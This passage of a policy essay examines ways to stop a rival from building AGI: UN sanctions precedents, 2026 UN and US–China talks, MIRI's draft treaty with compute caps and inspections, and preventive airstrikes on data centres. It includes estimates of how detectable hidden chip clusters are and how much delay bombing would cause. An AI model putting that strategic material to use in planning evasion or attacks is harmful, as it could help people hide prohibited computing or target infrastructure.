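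The Acheson–Lilienthal group's idea that an international body should own the dangerous plants carries over to AI. A data centre can serve customers one week and train a more capable model the next, so inspectors would again have to guess at intentions. If an international body owned all the largest data centres, any national one of that size would break the rules whatever it was used for. However, the American government already owned the plants it was offering to give up in 1946, while today's data centres belong to private companies that make money from them. A government would have to take them over before it could offer them.

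### Council bans on weaker states

The Council has repeatedly ordered states without a veto to give up weapons programmes. Iraq is the clearest success, but it took a war. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to surrender its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear programme. A trade embargo would continue until it complied. Inspectors could travel around the country, and they destroyed weapons including 48 missiles and more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

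Iraq hid some weapons and destroyed others without keeping records, so it could not prove later that it had destroyed them. The inspectors did not learn the extent of its biological programme until 1995, more than four years after they arrived. Meanwhile, the embargo ruined Iraq's economy. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and within weeks American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. China would also fear that inspectors in its AI laboratories would be used for spying, and it would have far more secrets to lose.

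After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. So the ban had largely worked, but the United States had not believed that it had. An AGI ban could fail in the same way, because a state would find it even harder to prove that it had no hidden copy of a model's weights.

North Korea has resisted a ban on its nuclear weapons for so long that the ban is almost pointless. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Later resolutions banned most of its exports and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea carried out five more tests, the last of them in 2017, and now has perhaps 50 warheads. It has evaded the sanctions partly through cybercrime. UN investigators suspected it of stealing about $3 billion in cryptocurrency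 between 2017 and 2023.

The sanctions on North Korea also depended on the cooperation of its neighbours China and Russia. Both voted for all the main resolutions up to 2017, but in May 2022 they vetoed new ones. By 2024 Russia was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, and that March it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel and China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain legally binding, but the Council no longer has independent investigators to report on who breaks them. Eleven countries, led by the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

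Iran's case is more mixed. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and that December it imposed sanctions. Iran instead expanded from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, although American and European restrictions on oil and banking probably hurt it more than the UN's did.

When the Council suspended its sanctions under that deal, it also ensured that no permanent member could veto their return. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025. A resolution to extend the relief won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September. China and Russia declared the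 snapback invalid. By then, Iran already had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

Diplomats could write a snapback into an AGI agreement, so that sanctions on a violator would begin unless the Council voted to stop them. Any permanent member could then keep the sanctions in place by vetoing that vote. Baruch had wanted a similar result. China and Russia accepted a snapback in 2015 because it applied to Iran, but it would be much harder to persuade the United States or China to accept one against itself. A great power could also deny that the sanctions existed, as China and Russia did in 2025.

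All three countries were far weaker than China, yet only the one that had just lost a war disarmed under the Council's orders. Sanctions are better suited to AI in one respect, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers, while North Korea and Iran could enrich uranium with equipment they made or smuggled. But the United States and its allies can already restrict those chips without asking the Council.

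### What the United Nations did in 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). France convened a meeting on 23 September 2026, during its presidency of the Council. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

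None of them asked for a ban on AGI, as far as press reports show. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure what models can do and secure channels for governments to share warnings. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

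The United States rejected the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. He was willing to discuss the technology as long as the talks did not lead to global governance. The day before, President Trump had dismissed international control as a "globalist scheme". Kratsios had already said in February that the United States "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

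China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead wanted a consensus-based global governance system "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency procedures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking to keep their lead through monopoly and called for more open-source development.

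The roles have reversed since 1946, when the leader proposed international control and the rival resisted it. China, now the rival, is asking for UN rules that the United States refuses. This is some evidence that China is interested in cooperation, though not strong evidence, because Beijing gives up nothing by calling for rules that Washington has promised to reject, and nothing on Fu's reported list would stop a Chinese training run. A system based on consensus would also let China block any rule it disliked. Russia also wants consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports Russia's view that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

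Smaller powers were keener on a UN role. France urged countries to write common rules within the UN, and Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war and sovereignty falls within the Security Council's remit (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Earlier that week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*).

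Two months later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the summit on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he wants it to include shared safety measures, common testing methods, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

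The framework would not be binding. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the summit sought principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or compulsory rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. In a video message reported by dpa-AFX, President Macron of France suggested giving such principles some force by requiring companies to accept those of the Paris Call for AI Security in order to sell in a country's market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

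Guterres raised the subject again at a Council debate later that month, asking for shared ways to verify AI risks and direct lines of communication between states, according to Yeni Şafak. None of these meetings produced a binding limit on building AGI. The Council is also unlikely to set up a permanent AI body soon, because its permanent members do not agree on one, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes. Some UN members doubt that the Council should have any role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

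### Why a leader might still go to the UN

A leader that expects a veto may still gain something by asking. In 1990 the United States had the Council's authority to fight Iraq, and a large coalition sent troops or paid most of the American costs. In 2003 it lacked that authority, and France and Germany opposed the war. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. The Council's vote explains only part of the difference, since Iraq had just conquered a neighbour in 1990. Still, a leader that needed foreign bases or chip suppliers would find it easier to get help if it had tried the UN first. A rival that vetoed the request would also have to defend itself in public, since the General Assembly now holds a debate after every veto.

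This works only if the proposal looks fair. If the United States asked for a ban that exempted its own laboratories, most governments would probably see it as an attempt to keep a monopoly, as Fu already alleges. A proposal that limited both countries would be more persuasive, but the United States would have to be willing to accept those limits if China unexpectedly agreed.

The UN could also help to establish facts. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. A month later the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The inspectors were right. A report on whether a Chinese project was close to AGI would be more believable from a technical body with members from many countries than from American intelligence.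 The UN has a scientific panel on AI but no inspectors, so the panel depends on what companies and governments choose to disclose. A report that the rival was close could prompt the leading state to attack.

The UN may be most useful against third states. A rival that could not buy enough chips might rent data centres in those countries, and a company facing strict rules at home might move to a country that had none. The Security Council dealt with a similar problem in 2004, when it voted unanimously, in Resolution 1540, to make every state pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The five permanent members agreed because they all feared terrorists. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons has the same appeal, and governments could pass it without settling who builds AGI first.

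Many countries are also new to the subject. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste. Rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI-related incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures given at the summit in Bridgetown. Help with testing and defence would give poorer governments a reason to cooperate on rules about chips and data centres.

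The Security Council could act on AGI within days if its permanent members agreed, as it did when it imposed an embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to reach an agreement first, which the Council could then impose on all other countries.

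## A treaty ban among the AI powers

The United States and China could negotiate a ban without waiting for the UN. The leading state could ask only its rival to stop, or both countries could accept the same limits.

A one-sided ban has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. Many of them already relied on American or Soviet protection. China has no such protector, and it joined the treaty only in 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test, as one of the five. A treaty that stopped Chinese AGI but not American AGI would leave China weaker every year and dependent on American promises, which is a clear case of the commitment problem. Nobody appears to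 have published a serious draft of such a treaty.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, released a detailed draft of a ban that would cover both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the two countries, that might last for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also stop most work on AGI, because the halt has to come before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research.

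### What the draft would prohibit

No new training run could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. On Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times that much compute and GPT-5 about 66 times, so the leading laboratories in both countries would have to stop training the kind of model they now sell. They could keep running their existing models and retrain them slightly, using up to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025. Many of them have public weights, so no treaty could take them out of circulation.

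Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. A developer would submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing, so an inspector from either country could block a run in the other. Smaller runs would need no approval, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

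These limits would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and register the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could keep their large data centres, but owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

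Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Other monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have few factories to watch, because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

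The most unusual restrictions are on research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit or control work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips. Governments would penalise offenders, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

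Controls on research have a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. AI would be a much larger field to control, since about 70,000 people attend its main conferences.

The draft also relies on whistleblowers to reveal what inspectors miss. It would forbid retaliation, cancel any secrecy contract that stopped people from reporting violations, and offer informants and their families asylum abroad. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden data centre could move to America. Beijing would probably call that defection, and a government running a secret project would consider the risk of informants when choosing its staff.

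### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public campaign against superintelligence, published an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could order an inspection by majority vote.

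The change makes the treaty easier for the two powers to accept but weakens it badly. If American intelligence suspected a secret Chinese site, the United States could request a "challenge inspection", and China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council could not approve the inspection without China's vote, and it could not formally find either country in breach without that country's vote. Each country would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft allows, and decide for itself what to do.

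Under the treaty, a government that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the other side would have to give within five days. It could then restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans and appeal to the Security Council. If those measures failed, or if there were no time for them, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

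The version of *Article XII* on the book's website is almost identical to the one in the November paper. Any member could act on "credible evidence" that a state was trying to build superintelligence or breaking the main limits, whether or not that state had signed. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publicly state its targets and what would make it stop. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate and not to treat the attack as aggression. The article claims a right of self-defence under the UN Charter, although the Charter refers to armed attack.

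A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even then, members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

The proposal to use force goes back to a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Thousands of people had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on training compute as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

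Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that states should be prepared to use conventional force even against a nuclear power, and should make that policy so clear that no government would test it. He also rejected violence by individuals.

Article XII puts this into treaty language, adds conditions and extends it to members that cheat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and no major arms control treaty authorises its members to bomb a country that never joined.

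The promise not to retaliate is the least credible part of the treaty. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would put its interests and public opinion ahead of Article XII, and a country outside the treaty would not be bound by it. If China cheated, the United States would still have to choose between accepting a Chinese AGI and risking a nuclear war, just as it would without a treaty. The article would be more useful against a third country, which could no longer hope that one great power would protect its project from the other.

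### What inspectors could see

The treaty depends on finding large groups of chips before they finish a prohibited training run. The table combines the paper's estimates of training speed and detectability with Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-5's training compute | Could another state find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 days | Almost certainly |
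| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 11 weeks | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 21 years | Doubtful |
| 16 | 2 years | 132 years | Very difficult |

Large clusters are harder to hide than small ones because they use more electricity. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. A government could disguise such a site as a factory, but inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant that used as much power. The chips in a 1,000-H100 cluster use only 0.7 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings could supply.

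So a country could probably break the formal limit in secret. Repeating GPT-5's training run undetected would be much harder, because a cluster small enough to hide would need about two years, and one fast enough to finish in a few months would probably be detected. This is a strength of the draft, because a violation too small to detect might also be too small to matter for some time.

Chips that have already left the official supply chain would be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips. Chinese companies also make some AI chips, and foreign inspectors would have trouble working out how many have been made, because the Chinese government could alter the records. The paper's timetable allows two years to find all the clusters of between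 16 and 100 H100s, although the treaty text requires them to be registered within 120 days.

Military sites pose a further difficulty. The draft would permit less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, because neither government would give the other's inspectors free access to its military computers. But a state that wanted to cheat would put its project at one of these sites.

### What inspectors could miss

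A fixed compute limit would become less effective over time, even with perfect knowledge of every chip, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after three years as a run 27 times larger does today. After four years the multiple would be 81, and a legal run would produce a model better than GPT-5.

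To hold capability steady, the treaty's technical body would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep unregistered, could do that much computing in 27 days. Inspectors would therefore have to look for ever smaller clusters and, after enough years, inspect home computers.

This is the reason for the research ban. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a legal training run would gain only about 3.4 times as much effective compute in three years. Limits on chips would also slow progress, since researchers use large numbers of them to test new methods. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years' worth of average progress. A small team with a comparable idea could make the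 treaty's limits ineffective before anyone noticed, since spy satellites cannot detect new methods.

Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. The draft therefore prohibits research on such training, though some of the methods are already public.

A ban would also leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research by much. They warn that once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask it to do as well as what they train, and it is unclear how well anyone could do that. The longer governments wait to impose a ban, the more capable the existing models will be. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, copies of quite advanced systems would remain on private machines around the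 world.

### The arms control dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Nuclear programmes have visible facilities and fairly narrow uses, while the same AI system can often serve a hospital or an army. Inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating would expose more military and commercial secrets than states are willing to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation a "dead zone" for arms control.

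The MIRI draft tries to avoid the problem by limiting the amount of compute, whatever its purpose. This settles one of the two difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because an inspector who finds an unapproved run of 10²⁵ FLOP does not need to know whether its owner wants a chatbot or a weapon. But it makes the other difficulty worse, because to measure that run and check the research behind it, inspectors would need access to code, data and staff, which are what companies and governments most want to protect.

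One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might agree on special hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since members could charge governments more and avoid losing access to valuable markets.

Such a cartel would be easier to set up than a ban, and it could make a crisis less dangerous by showing each side which systems the other's armed forces were using. But it would do little to stop AGI. A civilian model that could automate AI research would shift the balance of power even if its owner correctly labelled it civilian, and a government could put it to military use later.

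### Would either side keep to the ban?

A ban increases the reward for cheating. A secret project with 1,000 chips is hopelessly behind while everyone is racing, but if everyone else stops, it might become the most advanced in the world within a few years. Competitors that obeyed the ban would have to reassemble their research teams before they could respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and whoever built one first would die along with everyone else. They call AI development "a race to suicide". They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die.

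The reply works only if governments share the belief behind it. Suppose a government values sole control of a superintelligence at 10 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, both compared with keeping to the ban. It would expect to gain by cheating if it were more than about 91% confident that it could control the system. If it counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, that threshold would rise to about 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state which saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble, but they think those odds are far too optimistic.

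Many experts' estimates are closer to those odds than to certain death. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that AI outperforms people at every task. Dario Amodei has put the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Such figures would alarm a cautious government enough to sign a treaty, but a government that was reckless, or that trusted its own engineers more than the average expert, could still decide to cheat.

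Suspicion also weakens the reply. Tan's model implies that two governments that both feared extinction could still cheat if neither trusted the inspections, because holding back would not protect either one from a rival that built anyway.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb because a bomb is useful even if it is never fired. A government might similarly hope to build an AI system good enough to win a cyber conflict or speed up weapons research but not powerful enough to escape control. The argument from mutual suicide gives it no reason to refrain from building that system, though its engineers might be overconfident about where to stop.

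Inspections could still make cheating unattractive. If the other side had a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden project, a two-year project would have only an 8% chance of staying secret. If the monthly chance of discovery were 2%, that would rise to 62%. The treaty would probably be stable in the first case and unstable in the second, and nobody yet knows which is more realistic.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a joint ban, unlike an American pause, would stop China from using the time to catch up. American companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and if the treaty collapsed they would still have far more chips than their Chinese competitors. But under a strict limit on training, most of those extra chips would sit idle or only run old models.

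China would object to the draft's rules on chips. The draft restricts research on better AI chips and on how to make them, and the Executive Council, where the United States would have a veto, would have to approve transfers of chipmaking equipment. These rules would help inspectors but also preserve China's disadvantage in chips for as long as the treaty lasted. Beijing would probably demand access to foreign chips or some other compensation, and Washington would then have to strengthen the country it was trying to restrain.

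Both sides would also fear a sudden breakout, because the draft leaves the chips in place. A country that expelled the inspectors could repeat GPT-5's training run in about eight days with 100,000 H100s. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could extend the delay to a decade or more, but then nobody could use AI for ordinary purposes. Scher and colleagues mention a compromise in which each side could permanently disable the other's chips by remote control. This would partly solve the commitment problem, since neither side would have to trust a promise. But it would also let each side cripple the other's economy at the start of a war, and it would give hackers an obvious target.

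### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they have not agreed to anything that would limit how capable it becomes. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

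When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television on 20 November, but VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily check whether the other is complying, since a commander could approve a machine's recommendation without reading it.

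Bessent added that the understanding would not affect competition over AI. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI in Shenzhen.

The demand for a ban comes from outside the two governments' leadership. In the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged states to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of something a thousand times smarter than they are.

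Scher and colleagues expected governments to approach a ban gradually, and the talks of 2026 resemble their first steps. They suggest that heads of state first renounce certain uses of AI and open secure lines of communication. The United States and China would then tell each other every year, in confidence, where their main data centres are and what their most powerful systems can do, and would give notice of large training runs. They would limit training only after inspectors had tested ways of checking the limits. The two governments have an incident channel and an unwritten promise about military decisions, but they have not announced any exchange of information about data centres or any duty to warn each other before a large training run.

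## Airstrikes on a rival's data centres

If a rival will not accept limits, the leading state could use weapons it already has to bomb the data centres where the rival trains its models. But a raid would leave much of the rival's project intact, so its value depends on how long it delays the rival and how the rival responds.

### What bombs would destroy and what would survive

Bombs could destroy a data centre's chips, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. The chips would be the hardest part for China to replace, because American export controls limit what it can buy and its own factories make fewer advanced ones. China makes most of its own electrical equipment, so it could restore power sooner.

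The model weights would probably survive. Kimi K2 Thinking's weights take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Engineers also save copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals in case the training run crashes. If the rival kept a recent copy elsewhere, it could resume training from it on other chips. It would also still have its published methods and most of its researchers, who usually work away from the data centres.

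A strike would therefore delay the rival rather than stop it. Suppose the rival needs ten more months of work with all its chips, and would take a year to replace any it lost. If a raid destroyed half of them, the rival would do six months' worth of work during that year and the remaining four months' worth afterwards. It would finish after 16 months instead of ten.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if ten months of work remain | Delay if one month of work remains |
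|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1 week |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 10.8 months | 9 months |

These figures assume that progress depends only on the number of chips. The delay would be shorter if the rival could rent chips abroad, and longer if export controls stopped it from replacing the chips it lost.

A raid works best against a project that depends on one or two sites, and it usually causes less delay as the project nears completion. But the leader will know more about the rival's project if it waits. Once the rival has finished its AGI, a raid can only reduce how many copies the rival can run. A rival that lost 90% of its chips would still have AGI, though it could do only a tenth as much with it.

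The rival could rebuild quickly if it could get chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to turn an old factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips. Money might not be the main obstacle for a government that thought its security was at stake. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts worldwide spending on AI data centres this year at almost $1 trillion.

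The rival could also retaliate by striking the leader's data centres. If each side destroyed half of the other's chips and both took a year to rebuild, both projects would be delayed by about six months, and the leader would have started a war without lengthening its lead. The United States has many more chips than China, so it could lose more and still be ahead. But it depends on chip factories in Taiwan, which are within easy range of Chinese missiles.

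### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. This was the first known wartime attack on commercial data centres.

According to Amazon, drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike near a site in Bahrain damaged equipment there. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

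Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack disabled much of two zones. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported problems. Amazon advised customers to restore their data from backups and move their work to other parts of the world. Customers with copies elsewhere could do this fairly quickly, but repairing the buildings was much slower. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, and at the end of April Amazon still expected repairs in the region to take several months.

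Iran's Revolutionary Guards then threatened other companies, naming American technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as targets. In April they threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abu Dhabi.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that the attack knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline. Amazon reported only damage to its cloud services, and outsiders cannot easily tell what military work, if any, ran on them.

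The attack showed that a much weaker state could use drones to put large data centres out of action for months, even in countries with modern air defences. It did not show whether bombing can halt an AI programme, because the sites mostly ran ordinary business software and were not training a leading model. It also did not show what would happen if a state bombed data centres in a nuclear power, because these sites were in the Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so it risked less by attacking them than a state at peace would.

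### What makes a preventive attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, have studied when the race to AGI might lead to such an attack. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, takes a political view and does not try to predict whether anyone will build AGI. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

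Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The pressure to attack grows if leaders also expect rapid change and think that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead. If AGI spreads slowly, the pressure is weaker, as in Powell's model.

Whether an attack would work also depends on what the rival needs to build AGI. If progress continues to depend on a few enormous data centres, destroying them could cause a serious delay. But if a new method let a rival build AGI with a few thousand chips, the attacker might not find them. The target can also limit the damage from an attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single loss would be crippling.

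An airstrike risks retaliation, a wider war, lost trade and the anger of other governments. A state may therefore prefer a cyberattack that nobody can trace. It may also attack a weak rival but not a strong one, even if it fears the strong one more.

Finally, a state is more willing to attack if it thinks it will have to fight anyway, or that a stronger rival will make demands it cannot accept. Fighting early then looks safer than waiting. In the worked example of the declining leader, this is the case where the leader expects to get nothing once the rival has AGI. Convincing assurances could reduce the pressure to attack without changing anyone's technology.

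A government could be certain that AGI would transform the balance of power and still not attack, if it thought that the raid would fail or lead to nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash say that leaders might risk an attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that they could use force without starting a general war. It is hard to believe that force could be used against China without starting such a war.

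They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Of the scenarios they examine, they find an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. The abstract of the version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the same. A leader that already has AGI knows more about what AGI can do, and may have new weapons to attack with. A state that is behind has to risk a war over a technology that might never work. On this reasoning, the leader is more likely to attack, although the state behind may be more afraid.

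RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the research, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. IAPS expects Beijing to follow American AI closely, but says that a larger share of influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share that doubt have little reason to bomb data centres. If they changed their minds suddenly, perhaps after an American breakthrough, they might have very little time to decide whether to attack.

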